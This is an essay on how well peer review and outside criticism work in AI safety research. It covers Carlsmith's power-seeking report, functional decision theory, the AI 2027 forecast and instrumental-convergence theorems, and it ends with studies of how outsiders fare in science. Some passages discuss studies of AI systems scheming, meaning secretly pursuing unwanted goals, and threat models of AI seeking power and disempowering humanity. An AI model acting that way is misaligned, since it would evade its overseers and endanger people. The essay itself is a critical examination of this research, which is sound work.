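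The risk is real, but peer review protects against it less than the argument assumes. Reviewers missed many planted errors in the medical trials, and they can check little in a forecast. A funder who ignored everything outside journals would also have missed most of the field's early work. In the critics' favor, a journal makes at least two people read a paper in full and lets them demand changes, even if they miss a lot.

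### Why some researchers don't submit their work

In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer describes, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, summarised the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They said that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, that they were too busy, and that nobody wanted to do it.

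Krueger answered that strangers might have useful expertise, particularly as more machine-learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. A group could learn to write papers or hire someone who knew how, and funders could make grants conditional on work that outsiders can follow. More cynically, Krueger suggested that researchers who do not publish protect themselves from competition, because anyone who wants to enter their area has to come to them, and more skilled rivals are less likely to show that their work is wrong.

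Several readers rejected the suggestion of a hidden motive. They said that researchers had weighed the effort of writing papers and judged it too great, and that for some projects it would seriously reduce the time left for research. Others replied that this reasoning leaves out most of the benefit. The author does the work of writing a clear paper, but other researchers gain most from it, so authors will write fewer such papers than would be best for the field.

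A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* gave reasons that have more to do with the conferences: four months counts as a fast decision, few reviewers know alignment, and many put little effort into their reports. The commenter also doubted that private feedback from colleagues solved the problem, because criticism from people who think differently is unpleasant to receive and takes work to use, so authors will ask for too little of it even when it is available.

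That also weakens the first of the reasons Krueger collected. If researchers already work with everyone they want to hear from, they are unlikely to hear objections that those people have not thought of. According to Transformer, machine-learning researchers who study language have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the computations inside a neural network, ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. A reviewer who knew those methods could have pointed them out.

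### Scheming and the ape-language experiments

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, gives the most pointed warning about insularity. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported that chimpanzees had learned signs and could combine them into something like sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the projects, later studied recordings of his chimpanzee and concluded that it was mostly copying or responding to its trainers.

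Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see the same dangers in studies of AI scheming. A transcript in which a chatbot appears to plot against its developers may reflect a prompt that encouraged the behaviour, or stories about rebellious machines in the training data. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they add that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers. These authors belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, and may over-interpret results that fit their fears.

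The comparison does not show that any particular finding is wrong. Terrace's doubts were convincing because he went back to the recordings, not because ape researchers were friends. AI experiments are in some respects easier to check than ape studies. A team can publish every transcript, and others can run the same prompts without the suspicious wording if they have access to the same model. But Navaie found no independent replication cited in the ten alignment papers described earlier.

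Summerfield and colleagues take the danger of scheming seriously and see it as a reason for stricter methods. Their criticism supports running more experiments with control conditions. It would apply equally to a researcher who was convinced that AI is harmless and dismissed every worrying transcript as role-play.

### Attempts to start a journal

In 2021, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* proposed a journal run by editors from the main research groups. Each paper would have at least one reviewer from a different part of the field. The reviewers would be named, because the field was so small that authors could guess who they were anyway. Critics objected that the journal would have little prestige. A safety researcher commented that some colleagues already assumed a paper in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence was probably not worth reading. Others feared that a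 separate journal would isolate the field further from mainstream machine learning.

One commenter thought a journal might make sense within a few years and set out rough conditions for it, including several well-known professors willing to edit it and more than 20 excellent papers a year that could not get into the top existing venues. The commenter estimated that there were then about two such papers a year, and that leading AI conferences and journals had accepted about ten AI safety papers over the previous year.

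These guesses roughly indicate the scale, but not the share of AI safety work that goes through peer review. By August 2021 the Alignment Forum had published about 2,000 posts in three years, but many were short notes or discussions that nobody would submit to a journal. To measure the share, someone would have to decide which posts report research and which papers count as safety work, then check whether each one later appeared at a conference. The share would also vary by type of work, since an experiment on a current model suits a machine-learning conference better than an essay on the goals a future model might have does.

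ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, began in 2024 and led to a first formal venue for papers. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the first issue contained nine workshop papers, and a second was planned for after the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. *Announcing ILIAD 2026* describes a third meeting, again for more than 100 people.

The ODYSSEY organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors and reviewers argued about these abstracts less than the organisers had feared. *An alignment journal features and policies* puts the total cost at about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond later, perhaps because their pay did not depend on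 it.

That experience shaped a larger project, a journal called *Alignment*, which MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced in *An alignment journal coming soon*. It would take submissions from April 2026 at the earliest and begin with theoretical and conceptual work, which has trouble getting into machine-learning conferences. The plans include paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper, depending on the paper's length and the review's quality and speed. Under one proposed scale, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review submitted two weeks early with the reviewer abstract would earn $1,500.

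Reviewers would stay anonymous until a paper was accepted, when the journal would normally publish their names. Anyone could volunteer to review a submission, and editors would invite at most one person suggested by the author. The journal also aims to recruit reviewers from related disciplines. This system has several advantages of a forum, but also obliges reviewers to read the whole paper. However, payment may attract reviewers who are quick rather than thorough, and editors could favour their friends when judging which reviews were excellent.

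The reviewer abstract may turn out to be the most useful of these ideas, because readers can learn from it which weaknesses remain, and not only that the paper met some standard. However, authors may withdraw a paper if they can't agree with the reviewer on the wording, so a reviewer who wants the paper published has some reason to soften the criticism. MacKinlay and Riedel also said the journal did not yet plan to publish replications of experiments. It would therefore do little at first about the problem Summerfield and colleagues describe.

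### When critics share friends and funders

According to Transformer, donors close to effective altruism support many safety groups and also fund training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. Researchers, funders and lab employees often live in the same few cities and are friends, former colleagues or partners. The testing group METR began as a project of an organisation whose founder had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. People interviewed by Transformer generally thought that those involved handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

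These ties can weaken criticism even when everyone acts in good faith. A researcher may decide that a small error is not worth a quarrel with a friend. People who find the basic case for AI risk unconvincing are less likely to join the field, so most comments come from readers who already accept it. Researchers who learned the subject from the same essays also tend to overlook the same doubtful steps in an argument.

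Suppose three reviewers each have a one-in-three chance of noticing a faulty premise. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is about 70%. If they think so alike that they always notice the same things, the chance stays at one in three. An author who hears no objections will probably become more confident in either case, but has much less reason to in the second.

Researchers in the field evidently do criticise each other's methods, however. Shah remarked that one would have to pick out particular subgroups to find uncontroversial alignment work. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it partly on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind scaled back some of its own work on the subject in 2025. Agreement is more likely to mislead researchers about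 assumptions that nearly all of them share, such as the assumption that AI far more capable than people could arrive soon.

Transformer documents the social and financial ties through interviews and examples, but does not measure how much they alter anyone's judgement. The new journal has promised figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, but these would not measure it either. Researchers could test this directly by sending the same AI risk papers to reviewers inside and outside the community, much as NeurIPS sent papers to two committees, and asking each group to judge which of the other's criticisms were correct. The number of sound objections that only the outsiders raised would give a first estimate of what the community's own reviewers miss.

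## What happened when particular AI risk arguments were reviewed?

Critics have published detailed reviews of Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, a theory of rational choice from MIRI, the AI 2027 scenario, and the general claim that capable agents tend to seek power. These are not a representative sample, since most arguments in the field never attract this much attention. But in each case readers can compare the objections with what the authors did next.

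### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

In 2021 Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made public a long report on whether AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these gives the probability that all six hold:

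0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer and others to review the draft. Twelve of these reviews are public, many with Carlsmith's replies. Most reviewers gave their own probability for each premise. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI), with a median just under 3%. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of Thorstad, Daniel Kokotajlo (who was nearly as pessimistic as Soares) and a group of superforecasters who reviewed the report later.

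| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
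| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives Kokotajlo a result about two million times Thorstad's. Most of the gap comes from two premises. Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's for the difficulty of building safe systems and 190 times for disempowerment, a combined factor of about 140,000. They barely differ on whether the technology will exist.

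None of the reviewers found an error that refuted Carlsmith's argument. Ben Garfinkel doubted the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, at least as Carlsmith stated it, and thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, wanted more attention to the balance of power between safe and unsafe AI systems, and to the possibility that people would give up power voluntarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that AI systems nobody had corrected would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and possibly better ones.

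Soares and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, objected to the structure of the argument because they thought a long chain of premises leads people to underestimate the risk. Soares wanted to treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right, which can change the estimate a lot. If a reader gives 80% to each of six steps, the probability of catastrophe is 26% if catastrophe requires all six, but 74% if survival does. Kokotajlo shared the worry about long chains, and gave an overall estimate of 65% although the probabilities of the premises in the table multiply to only 44%.

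In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that the problem was real but replied that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of both catastrophe and its absence. The response is reasonable, but it leaves readers with several versions of the argument and no agreed way to choose between them.

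Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The company Good Judgment asked a group of them to review the report, again with funding from Open Philanthropy (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). They first worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and made their last forecasts in May 2023. They thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, which on its own would have doubled the final figure, but they were much more doubtful that AI would then disempower humanity.

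Their answers also varied with the question. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median overall forecast was 1%. When Good Judgment asked about existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, they said 6%. The longer period explains some of the difference, but a reader who knew only one of these numbers could easily misjudge what the group believed.

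In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his own estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The invited reviewers' median was below 5%, so he was evidently not just moving towards them. The superforecasters' reviews then pushed his estimate down, but only "somewhat". He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, and was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He was also reluctant to defer to them on the last premise, which is largely an ethical question about whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

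Carlsmith accepted that the superforecasters' lower estimates called for some change in his own, and the reason applies to anyone who asks for a review. An author who would have become more worried after a higher estimate from reviewers has to become less worried after a lower one. The size of the change depends on what the author expected. Suppose an author starts at 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the forecasters will come out lower, and would have gone up to 14% if they hadn't. The lower result should then bring the author down to 9%, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%. Carlsmith had expected superforecasters to be less worried, so a small change was defensible, but an author who always expects critics to disagree will learn very little from their disagreement.

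### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory concerns rational choice in general, but it grew out of MIRI's research on how advanced AI agents might reason. Yudkowsky and Soares offered it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a replacement for philosophers' standard theories. The best known of these is causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action with the best expected consequences.

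Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000 to keep a secret, and exposure would cost the victim $50,000. Someone who has already received the demand loses less by paying, so causal decision theory recommends paying. Suppose also that blackmailers are good at guessing who will pay, and target 90% of the people who would pay but only 5% of those who would refuse. On average, people who would pay then lose 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000, while people who would refuse lose 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, even after the demand has arrived. Roughly speaking, it holds that the agent should consider what would happen if its way of making decisions led it to pay or to refuse, because the blackmailer's guess also depends on how the agent makes decisions.

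Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper on functional decision theory to a philosophy journal. Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist and one of its referees, recommended major revisions and resubmission. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz later published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which referees rarely do.

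Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong and calls its advice in cases like blackmail "insane", but concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts. Schwarz based the recommendation on other faults. One was that Yudkowsky and Soares kept switching between asking what would happen if the agent refused and asking what would happen if the theory recommended refusing. The answers can differ, and the case for the theory depends on the second question.

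Another gap is harder to fix. To compare two options, the agent has to suppose that the theory recommends each of them in turn. But what the theory recommends in a given situation is a mathematical fact, so at least one of these suppositions is mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to calculate probabilities on such a supposition, and listed this as the theory's main open question. Schwarz pointed out that in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a falsehood. From the false supposition that the theory recommends paying, an agent could then conclude both that the blackmailer will strike and that the blackmailer will stay away. Without a rule to prevent this, the theory gives no definite advice.

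Schwarz also disputed the claim that agents who follow the theory do better than others, because which agents do better depends on how one measures success. In the example above, refusers do better on average, but payers do better among people who have received a demand. In another of Schwarz's cases, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. The theory implies that they should have children, because if it implied otherwise, they would probably not exist. People who follow the theory in this situation lead worse lives than people who don't.

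Schwarz's remaining complaints were more routine. Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned two similar proposals, by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. They said that a well-known theorem supporting causal decision theory would carry over to their own theory, although their theory seemed to violate the theorem's first two conditions. They also misdescribed the rival theories in several places. Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision, and denied that their position outside academia had counted against them. This is Schwarz's own account of his review, but his objections are specific enough to check against the paper.

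Most of the replies defended the theory rather than the paper. In the LessWrong discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one commenter said the blackmail case was impossible because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never target a refuser. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had applied the theory to blackmailers who sometimes guess wrong, so a refuser could still be blackmailed. A user called dxu argued that the person facing the demand might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whose choice determines what the blackmailer predicts and whose refusal protects the real victim. dxu added that philosophers were almost incapable of noticing the assumption that this argument rejects. A critic replied that the paper never states or defends the unusual view of the self that dxu relied on, so it was too early to blame philosophers for being rigid.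 Schwarz read dxu's comment and found no argument in it.

*A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* answers Schwarz's examples one by one, but its author considered the questions about the clarity of the paper Schwarz reviewed irrelevant, though they were what mattered to the journal. An author who treats a referee's report as an attack on the conclusion can easily miss the criticisms that must be addressed to get the paper published.

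A version of the theory did pass peer review. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Levinstein, the philosopher who also reviewed Carlsmith's report. They presented functional decision theory as a solution to problems that trouble its rivals, and acknowledged that stating it fully would require a theory of mathematically impossible suppositions. This was the central gap that Schwarz identified, so the journal accepted the paper with that gap acknowledged but still open. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many rationalists, as people around LessWrong often call themselves, took the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as at an impasse.

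Yudkowsky and Soares never gave a probability that the theory was correct, so nobody can measure how much the report changed their confidence. Soares evidently still thought the theory worth defending. Review improved how supporters presented the theory but did little to reduce the two sides' disagreement about whether it is correct.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes far better than the best human experts at every intellectual task within about a year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo was the lead author, and Lifland was first author of the model its dates were based on. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

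The model forecasts when AI will do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. It relies on METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters put the horizon at 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and assumed that its first doubling would take 4.5 months. In one version of the model, which they gave a probability of roughly 40%, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

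The problem with this version takes one line of algebra. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, added up the time needed for an unlimited number of doublings:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman coders, so the forecast depended very little on how capable AI was at the time.

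titotal, a physicist who builds computer models and writes under a pseudonym, is not an AI expert and did the work in spare time, by reading the code as well as the description. Several faults were visible only in the code. The forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills to estimate when AI would reach the level of the best human, but the simulation did not use the result. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph that they had shared widely as an illustration of the forecast did not come from the model at all. One of their arguments for accelerating progress, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, in fact pointed to slower progress.

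titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only eleven data points, the choice of curve mattered more than the data.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal posted it. Lifland and Kokotajlo then replied underneath, agreeing that the graph was misleading, withdrawing the argument about release delays and promising to explain the model more clearly. They also paid titotal a $500 bounty. titotal corrected an accusation that the forecasters had left a parameter out of their write-up, since it was in one of the tables. Lifland and Kokotajlo kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended using judgement where data are lacking, and said they knew of no better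 model.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland defended the expectation of acceleration by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite. But Lifland also said that the shape of the curve before that point is very hard to set, which was a large part of titotal's complaint. The argument makes some acceleration plausible but gives no reason to expect it by 2027 rather than a decade later.

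The reply first said that the critique would not significantly move the forecasters' median dates, but Lifland later edited it to say that a significant change was plausible. The dates did move, although titotal's critique was only one of the causes. Lifland had already released a revised model that put superhuman coders about two years later, and he told AXRP that another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems before titotal did. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and 2030 after the project had built a new model. Lifland's median for superhuman coders had been 2030, and became 2032 for a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The forecasters thought some newspapers made too much of the change, and in AI Futures Project's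 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* they complained of substantial errors in the coverage.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from newer AI models. By the middle of the year, the forecasters had also stopped relying mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says time horizons have "huge weaknesses", including wide disagreement over how fast the trend accelerates, which had been central to titotal's critique. The forecasters now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts the present speed at 2 times normal, expects the excess over normal speed to double every 5 months, and sets the threshold for an automated coder at 20 times. The excess then has to grow from 1 to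 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

The original model gave a median of December 2028 for superhuman coders, but Lifland's personal forecast was 2030, to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. Lifland now thinks the later date looks more accurate and still adds time for unknown errors, though less than before because the new model has had more testing. Review can probably affect a forecaster's confidence most usefully by showing roughly how much to distrust the next model, even before anyone has found a fault in it.

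The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for a long-held view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called this absurd in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. Mowshowitz accepted several of titotal's points, including that the result with 15 nanoseconds showed something was wrong with the model, but saw the exchange as proof that open criticism works: "This is the peer! This is the review!" The authors had published their code, a capable critic had found faults in it, and they had corrected it.

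Mowshowitz is right about the quality of titotal's review, which is more thorough than what most journal referees would have written. But titotal originally planned to ignore *AI 2027* and looked into it only because it kept spreading. Mowshowitz considers this a sensible way to allocate attention and says that authors who want peer review should earn it with views. Under that approach, a forecast gets its most careful check after it has reached its largest audience, and most of those people will never read a critique almost as long as the original write-up.

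### Do capable agents tend to seek power?

Carlsmith's report and *AI 2027* both depend on the older idea of instrumental convergence. In Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, staying in operation, keeping one's present aims and acquiring resources would each help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out a four-step argument that some AI systems will be capable enough to be dangerous, some of these will have goals that conflict with ours, some of those will seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity will lose control as a result. Instrumental convergence supports the third step.

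Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the idea into theorems, which NeurIPS accepted in 2021. They show that for most possible goals, the best plan keeps options open. In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and later choose among three others. If someone assigns values to the four states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does best by staying on in three cases out of four. If staying on let it choose among 99 states instead of three, it would do best by staying on in 99 cases out of 100.

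The power-seeking theorems are about agents that act perfectly on goals drawn at random. Companies do not choose an AI's goals at random, and training does not produce perfect agents. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that such theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. Turner has also warned against using the theorems to predict how trained systems will behave.

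In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow granted the assumption of random goals and used decision theory to work out which choices a rational agent would favour. Gallow found that such an agent leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. The first tendency arises because a gamble's value is an average over its outcomes, and averages are seldom extreme, so a gamble is seldom the best of many options. Gallow found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

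The tendencies Gallow describes can also conflict. Seizing power from humanity would give an AI more choices, but an attempt might fail. An AI that can get most of what it wants without a fight may have good reason to avoid one. The strength of this reason depends on the AI's chance of winning, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

Even the claim that agents tend to keep their goals is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued in the same journal in 2025 that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to pursue it, because it no longer has the goal when the time comes to act on it. Their argument is about what rationality requires, so it offers limited reassurance about a trained system that resists changes to its goals for another reason, such as having learned to do so from its training data.

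Other philosophers have defended the broader case. Leonard Dung argued in *AI & Society* in 2024 that AI has a substantial chance of disempowering humanity within decades, from premises about both how developers will build and train systems and what is useful to an agent. Christian Tarsney, who had put the risk at 3.5% as a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, concluded in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) that there is some truth in the claim that they will, but that it may predict little. This is because one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly total power, since that would serve almost any goal.

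The version of the instrumental convergence argument that has best survived review is that a rational agent with unknown goals is somewhat more likely to choose actions that preserve its options, because having more options helps with a wide range of goals. This is much weaker than the claim that capable agents will seek power. A forecast of catastrophe also requires evidence about the goals that training produces and about whether an AI could expect to win a conflict. People who made the stronger claim on the basis of instrumental convergence alone should be less confident than they were, while those who already had independent evidence on those two questions have less reason to lower their confidence.

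### Would a journal have found the errors sooner?

*AI 2027* had the clearest errors, and its authors could run the code and see that titotal was right. They corrected the mistakes within weeks, and their forecasts moved by years. Critics of Carlsmith's report mostly offered different probabilities. Carlsmith could not check which were right and made a small adjustment. Schwarz's report contained both kinds of criticism. Its complaints about missing references and switched questions were easy to verify, but its verdict on blackmail was a matter of intuition. Authors seem to change their view when a critic can demonstrate a mistake, but keep it when the critic can only weigh the considerations differently. That may be reasonable in each case, but it means that review has almost no effect on the most important judgements in the field.

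Journals would not have been quicker in most of these cases. titotal's critique appeared in June 2025, about ten weeks after *AI 2027*, when an ordinary journal might still have been waiting for its referees. A referee could have found the infinite time horizon from the written description, but might not have opened the code. Garfinkel and Thorstad had both questioned instrumental convergence in their reviews of Carlsmith's draft, at least two years before Gallow's article. Gallow's journal article made the objection more exact by showing which parts of Bostrom's list have support and under what assumptions. For functional decision theory, however, a journal's review process obliged a specialist to read the paper closely and write down what was wrong with it.

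The advantage of journal review for *AI 2027* would have been a check before publication. According to titotal, the authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. The model was still published with its faults, perhaps because nobody had the specific job of testing it. The AI Futures Project could have hired two modellers to spend a week looking for faults in the code before release. The bounty it later paid titotal was at the bottom of the range that the planned journal *Alignment* intends to pay per review.

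The same people also appear repeatedly in these disputes. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Soares, Levinstein, Thorstad and Tarsney all reviewed Carlsmith's report, and each also wrote at least one of the other works described here. They disagree too sharply to be simply approving each other's work, but a dozen reviews from such a small pool are less independent than they look. titotal was not neutral either, and described the blog, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, as "usually about debunking singularity nerds". But titotal came from another field and found mistakes that many better-connected readers had missed.

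## Do outsiders get a fair hearing in science, and how often are they right?

titotal, the physicist who criticised *AI 2027*, got a quick hearing because anyone could run the code and see the faults. Most outsiders can't offer such easy proof, so their reception depends partly on who reviewers think they are.

### The name on the paper

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much an author's name matters by changing the name on one paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known junior researcher. The team invited about 3,300 researchers to review it for a journal. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. According to *Pandora's Box*, 821 agreed, and those who saw Smith's name were about a third more likely to agree than those who saw Inoua's.

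A famous name might attract reviewers who already admire the author, so the team also took people who had been willing to review the paper without knowing who wrote it, and randomly gave them one of the three versions. Of the reviewers who saw no name, 48% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only Inoua's name and 23% of those who saw only Smith's.

The study used only one paper in one field, the gap in fame between the paper's two authors was extreme, and both of them helped run the study. A reviewer may also have some reason to consider an author's record, since it is evidence about things the text can't show, such as how carefully the author handles data. But these reviewers had the whole paper, and it is hard to see how Smith's record could justify such a large difference.

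Weaker signs of status seem to matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence of bias. However, a university's name gives reviewers much less information about an author than a Nobel Prize does, and the ratings had no consequences.

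The best evidence from computer science comes from an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*). Each paper had four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and employers. Seeing them multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. If reviewers would recommend a paper 25% of the time without knowing its origin, a factor of 2.10 raises that to 41%. A frontier lab that publishes a safety report under its own name probably gets a similar advantage over an independent researcher.

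Hiding authors' names from reviewers helps, but not by much. After ICLR began doing this in 2018, scores for the most prestigious authors fell, but most of their papers were still good enough to be accepted. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers also disagreed with each other more. They may have agreed before partly because they all saw the same famous names. At 57 physics journals, whose publisher encouraged but did not require authors to anonymise their papers, *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* found that prestigious authors were less likely to do so. The policy still raised acceptance for the least prestigious authors by 5.6%.

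### Unfamiliar ideas

Outsiders may also do badly because their ideas are unusual. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested this in a 2016 study of grant proposals at a leading medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 expert evaluators, who scored 15 each without knowing who had written them. The team measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of the standard medical terms describing it had never appeared together in earlier research. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialty, perhaps because they could see more problems.

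An outsider with a new idea about a specialist's own subject may therefore face both disadvantages. The low scores don't prove that the evaluators were wrong, because many combinations remain untried for good reasons. The evidence from journals is less discouraging. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined submissions to 49 journals and found little connection between a paper's novelty and what reviewers recommended. More novel papers also got slightly more citations in their first year. But authors choose what they submit, and some may have held back their most unusual work.

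### Where outsiders have done well

Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions to scientific problems. More than 12,000 scientists took part. Those who submitted an answer were more likely to win if they considered the problem far from their own field. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani regarded as more marginal in the scientific establishment, also did better than men.

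This makes sense because companies usually posted a problem after their own specialists had failed to solve it, so the field's standard methods had often already failed. A chemist who recognised a biologist's problem as a familiar one in chemistry had something new to try. Scientists with nothing to offer could also choose not to enter. Even so, only about one submission in thirty won, because entrants solved about 30% of the problems and sent in about ten submissions for each.

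Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied how the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected their subfields. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those subfields, while people who had never worked with them published a little under 10% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

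The study suggests that established figures can keep good ideas out of a subfield just by dominating it. Newcomers were apparently reluctant to challenge a leading figure, or could not easily enter a field run by that person's close colleagues. The leading figures seldom seem to have blocked papers or grants themselves. But most of these newcomers were trained biologists with posts and publications who were outsiders only to the subfield, so their success is weak evidence about people who lack a degree or have never published.

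### The failures nobody counts

Neither study shows how often outsiders are right. A company can choose a winner by testing whether a new compound works, but no prize committee can test a claim about superhuman AI that way. Azoulay and colleagues counted published papers and their citations, so they missed newcomers whose work was never published. A highly cited paper may also still be wrong.

Famous examples are an unreliable guide to how often outsiders are right. Alfred Wegener was a meteorologist, and geologists rejected his theory of continental drift for decades before they accepted that continents move. People remember him because he was right about that. Suppose 1,000 outsiders challenge experts and 10 are right. If people remember those 10 and 5 of the most colourful failures, a reader who knows only those 15 cases will think outsiders are right two times in three, when the true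 rate is 1%.

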